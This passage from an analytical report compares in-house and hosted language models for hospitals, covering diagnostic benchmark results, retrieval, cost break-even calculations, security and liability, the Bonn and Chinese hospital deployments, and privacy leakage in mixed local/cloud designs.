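Gemma 4 31B got 179 of the radiology cases right, six fewer than GPT-5.1 and 11 fewer than Gemini. Further training on diagnostic cases helped the small models, raising Qwen3.5-35B from 84.1% to 87.9%, close to GPT-5.1. Munim and colleagues also write that gpt-oss-120b surpassed GPT-5.1 on eye disease, but the difference is one question. They reported whichever reasoning setting worked best for the gpt-oss models, which slightly inflates those models' scores.

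Picking from a list is easier than making a diagnosis unaided, so the test may understate the gap. The models also did worse at managing eye disease than at diagnosing it (73% versus 87% for GPT-5.1), and management is closer to what physicians mostly ask about.

On narrow tasks, a small model can nearly match GPT-4o after training. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, used models to identify from head-scan reports whether bleeding in the skull was new, old or mixed. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 0.667 as downloaded, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. After training on 2,000 real reports that GPT-4o had labelled, it scored 0.845, compared with 0.850 for GPT-4o. Training on 2,000 reports that GPT-4o had invented did not improve its score.

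The test had only 100 reports from one institution, and two of the four categories had five or six positive cases each. The score was 0.812 when the team used a separate set of reports to choose the amount of training data, so the match with GPT-4o may be partly luck. The trained model also inherits GPT-4o's mistakes, and both often confused old bleeding with other dark areas on a scan. The team had to send 2,000 de-identified reports to a hosted model before it could build this private system.

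*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested 15 open-weight models on medical reports and found that, even without special training, performance approached that of expert annotators, provided the task was clearly defined.

Small models seem to have more trouble writing summaries. In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), a fine-tuned Mistral model, which a hospital could run itself, invented and omitted information more often than the hosted models. A medical expert read only three summaries per model, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

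### Why a smaller model may be enough with retrieval

A model that answers from memory needs the relevant fact in its weights, and a larger model can store more facts. If a search supplies the fact, the model mainly has to recognise it and restate it correctly. The MedCite results fit this explanation, since Llama-3-8B trailed GPT-4o by 16 percentage points without documents and by 8 with them.

*Generating Long-Form Answers to Biomedical Questions* tests how much a model's size still matters when the search results are the same. Bakker and Kamps, who produced the University of Amsterdam's entries in the 2025 BioGen evaluation, gave two open-weight Llama models the same ten PubMed abstracts for each of 30 questions. They stored the larger model's weights less precisely so that it would fit on two processors.

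| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 100% | 100% |
| Necessary sentences | 60% | 72% |
| Unnecessary sentences | 20% | 14% |
| Harmful sentences | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Average time to write an answer | 4.8 seconds | 37.8 seconds |

Experts accepted every answer from both models, which suggests that an 8-billion-parameter model can be good enough to address the question. But a larger share of the small model's sentences were harmful. If its answers averaged ten sentences, it wrote about nine harmful sentences, while the large model wrote one or two. These counts are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

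Small models also make mistakes when they read sources. Hassan, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems*, added retrieval to older open-weight models, and the share of answers with factual errors fell from 35% to 14%. Of the errors that remained, 32% came from misreading statistics and 28% from applying a finding to people unlike those in the study. Only 42% of the answers had clear sources. VerifAI's developers trained a small model to cite much more consistently, but that training does not teach it to interpret a trial.

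A hospital that wants answers from the literature should therefore probably buy enough hardware for a medium-sized model. The extra processor costs little compared with the staff who run the system. A wait of 38 seconds is annoying, but better hardware would shorten it.

### When in-house is cheaper

An in-house system has a large fixed cost, mainly for hardware and staff, and a small cost per question. Most hosted models charge only for use. The two options cost the same at:

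break-even queries per year = fixed yearly cost / (hosted cost per query − in-house cost per query)

Suppose the in-house system costs €200,000 a year, a hosted query costs €0.05 and an in-house query adds €0.01. The break-even point is 200,000 / 0.04 = 5 million queries a year. A hospital with 10,000 staff would get close to this only if everyone asked 40 questions a month, about the average for active OpenEvidence users. At 1 million queries a year, the in-house system would cost €210,000 and the hosted one €50,000, so the hospital would pay an extra €160,000 a year for privacy and control.

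These figures are illustrative. The fixed cost is plausible for a large model, since $240,000 of hardware spread over three years comes to $80,000 a year, and the rest would pay for electricity and one or two engineers. The hosted price is probably too high for a simple question. Mansuri and colleagues give GPT-4o's 2026 price as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, a question with ten 650-token abstracts and a 500-token answer would cost about two cents. At €0.02 per hosted query, the break-even point rises to 20 million queries.

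Other hosted options are cheaper still. A hospital can pay a company to run an open-weight model for it, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower. OpenEvidence is free to verified physicians, so no in-house system can beat it on price. In-house models compare better for research agents, which use far more tokens because they run the model dozens of times per question. If a hosted query costs €0.50 and an in-house one €0.10, the in-house system breaks even at 500,000 queries a year.

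Published cost comparisons disagree widely, mostly because they assume different amounts of use. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that the same work cost 2 to 26 times less on owned hardware than through an API. For one model, the cost of a benchmark run fell from $92.07 to $6.85. But a benchmark can keep the processors busy, whereas a hospital would use them less at night, when its doctors ask few questions. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) shows the effect of use on cost in a case study of one software developer. Hardware reserved for that developer cost 22% more than the API, while a share of the same hardware cost 71% less.

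Hospital servers can be idle most of the time. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-week pilot at University Hospital Bonn on a server with eight data-centre processors. In its busiest hour, the server received 40 requests and never handled more than two at once.

Mansuri and colleagues estimate that in-house processing breaks even at about 900 reports a year, but this figure makes sense only for a hospital that already has a busy server with some time to spare. Their calculation leaves out staff and charges each report only for the seconds it occupies the processor. This implies that the processor is busy for 4,000 hours a year, enough for 18 million reports. If a hospital bought the $8,000 processor for this task alone and used it for three years, it would need about 1.1 million reports a year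 to break even.

For most hospitals, cost is a reason not to run their own model. It becomes a reason to run one when many departments share the hardware or when the hospital wants to process millions of old records.

### Keeping the system safe

A hospital that runs its own model takes over work that a provider would otherwise do. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for summarising patient records, lists packaging, monitoring and upgrading the model, and tuning its performance. The model also needs a web interface, a login system and other software, most of it open source, any of which can have security flaws.

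Hospitals have less time to fix such flaws than they used to. Attackers can study a published security fix to find the flaw it repairs. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The same approach should work on the software that runs a hospital's model, so installing updates once a month may be too slow.

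The team in Bonn reduced this risk by cutting the system off from the internet. Firewall rules block outgoing connections, automated tests check that they work, and the software shuts down if a forbidden connection becomes possible. This protects patient data even if one component has a flaw. But a system that cites the literature needs new papers and retraction notices, so someone has to bring these in through a controlled route.

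Updating the index takes little computing power. Stuhlmann and colleagues built a keyword index of 2.4 million abstracts in 156 minutes. At that rate, all 24 million abstracts in their full system would take about 26 hours. The greater danger is that an automatic update fails unnoticed. Outdated documents caused about a quarter of the errors that remained in Hassan and colleagues' system. A hospital could catch a failed update by asking the system each week for a paper published the week before.

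Hosted services also come with safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. Providers commonly screen questions and answers for dangerous content, such as encouragement of self-harm. A hospital can manage without some of these filters if only its staff use the system, but it would need its own before letting patients use it. A provider with thousands of customers can also correct an error for all of them after one reports it. A hospital running its own model learns mostly from the errors its own users encounter, so it may take a long time to find one that affects one answer in 10,000.

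### Who is liable when the hospital is the operator

If a hosted tool gives a wrong dose, the hospital may have a claim against the provider, depending on the contract. Open-weight licences usually exclude liability, so a hospital that runs the model itself may have to bear the cost of a lawsuit alone.

A hospital's legal duties depend on what it does with the model. In Bonn, the hospital's compliance department concluded that the hospital was a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, and not a "provider", which has heavier duties. The hospital had limited the system to supporting radiologists with text and ruled out autonomous clinical decisions. A hospital that retrains a model and uses it to recommend treatments could have a provider's duties, and possibly those of a medical device manufacturer, so it should get legal advice first.

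*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that China's rules focus on the companies that supply AI services and place relatively few direct constraints on how hospitals test and use a model. The review recommends extending the rules to hospitals. This seems right, because when a hospital downloads a general-purpose model and uses it for diagnosis, only the hospital knows how the model will be used.

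### What hospitals have done

University Hospital Bonn needed agreement from its board, data protection officer, information security officer, compliance department and works council (the staff's elected representatives) before the system could handle patient data with names included. Staff must complete a course on AI before they can log in.

Some of the conditions make errors harder to investigate. The data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days, so an investigator who learns of a wrong answer after six weeks may find no record of it. The works council reasonably ruled out using usage statistics to monitor employees, so the hospital would need the council's agreement, or anonymous counts, to measure how often staff open the sources.

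In the July 2025 pilot, 22 radiologists, most of them still in training, used DeepSeek-R1 with ten prepared prompts. They then reported any critical errors, meaning those that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. Nobody reported any for six of the ten tasks, including translating reports and simplifying them for patients. The worst task was drafting a conclusion from the findings, where three of 16 users reported critical errors and two of those three reported more than one. Using the model to code diagnoses saved little time because staff had to verify every code.

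The pilot suggests that the model is better at rewriting a text than at drawing conclusions from it. The pilot can't be used to estimate an error rate, because it relied on busy radiologists to notice errors, and clinicians often miss errors in fluent text. The system now serves a hospital with more than 10,000 employees, most of whom do not work in radiology.

Chinese hospitals deployed models faster but published less about them. Jiang and colleagues searched the websites and official social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found 58 deployments of DeepSeek in 48 of them by June 2025. The first came on 10 February, less than four weeks after the release date the review gives for DeepSeek, and there were 37 by 10 March. At least 37 of the 58 ran on private systems. According to *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, Peking Union Medical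 College Hospital runs the full 671-billion-parameter model locally, and the PLA General Hospital runs DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend processors, which reduces its dependence on American chips.

Most of these hospitals used the model for more than rewriting text. Of the 58 deployments, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 with choosing treatments or drugs. Hospitals mentioned an assessment before launch for only 21 deployments, gave results for 13, and explained their testing methods for none. They reported 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, while studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with known answers found 62% to 89%. Hospitals may have run tests that they did not publish, and their cases may have been easier than those in the studies. But without the methods, outsiders cannot tell whether the systems were safe, and they cannot independently test a private deployment. Only one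 hospital mentioned tracing citations as a safeguard.

### Mixed designs and what they leak

A hospital could use a local model for anything that involves a patient's record and a hosted one for general questions. The local model would read the referral letter of the woman with high blood pressure in the 34th week of pregnancy. The doctor would ask the hosted model which drugs are suitable at that stage of pregnancy, and that question reveals almost nothing about her. Patient data can still leak if staff paste the letter into the wrong window, or if a filter that sorts the questions makes a mistake.

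Some systems try to automate the separation by having a local model rewrite each question before it goes to the hosted model. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) gives the example of a 67-year-old who had a stent fitted at a named hospital three months ago, takes aspirin daily and wants advice on exercise. Together, these details can identify the patient, but useful advice depends on some of them. The best solution is to remove the hospital's name, give the age as "late sixties" and leave the rest, since neither change affects the advice. Rare diseases are harder to handle because the diagnosis is the detail most likely to identify the patient and also the one most needed for the advice.

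The quality of the rewriting depends heavily on the local model. *PrivScope* (2026) found that simply instructing a local model to remove private details was unreliable, because the results varied with the model's writing style. If a hospital's local model is too weak to answer a question, it may also be too weak to hide the private details in it.

When a local and a hosted model work together more closely, their answers improve but more private data leaks. In *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026), a local model with access to private context and a hosted model without it wrote each answer together. They scored 66.4 on a medical test, compared with 50.1 for the local model alone and 38.7 for the hosted one. But the hosted model has to receive each new word to continue the text, so its provider can read private details as they appear in the answer.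 Splitting one model and sending its intermediate results instead of words does not solve the problem, because *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in healthcare LLMs, warns that others can link those results to patient data.

Even a question with no personal details can reveal what the organisation is doing. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) gives the example of a public health authority asking a hosted model how to allocate resources among hospitals. It proposes that the local model turn the problem into a different one with the same structure, ask the hosted model to solve that, and apply the solution to the real problem. This could work for planning, because a method for dividing ventilators among hospitals also works for dividing trucks among depots. It would not work for most questions about the literature, such as a drug company's questions about its target protein, because an answer about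 a different protein would be useless.
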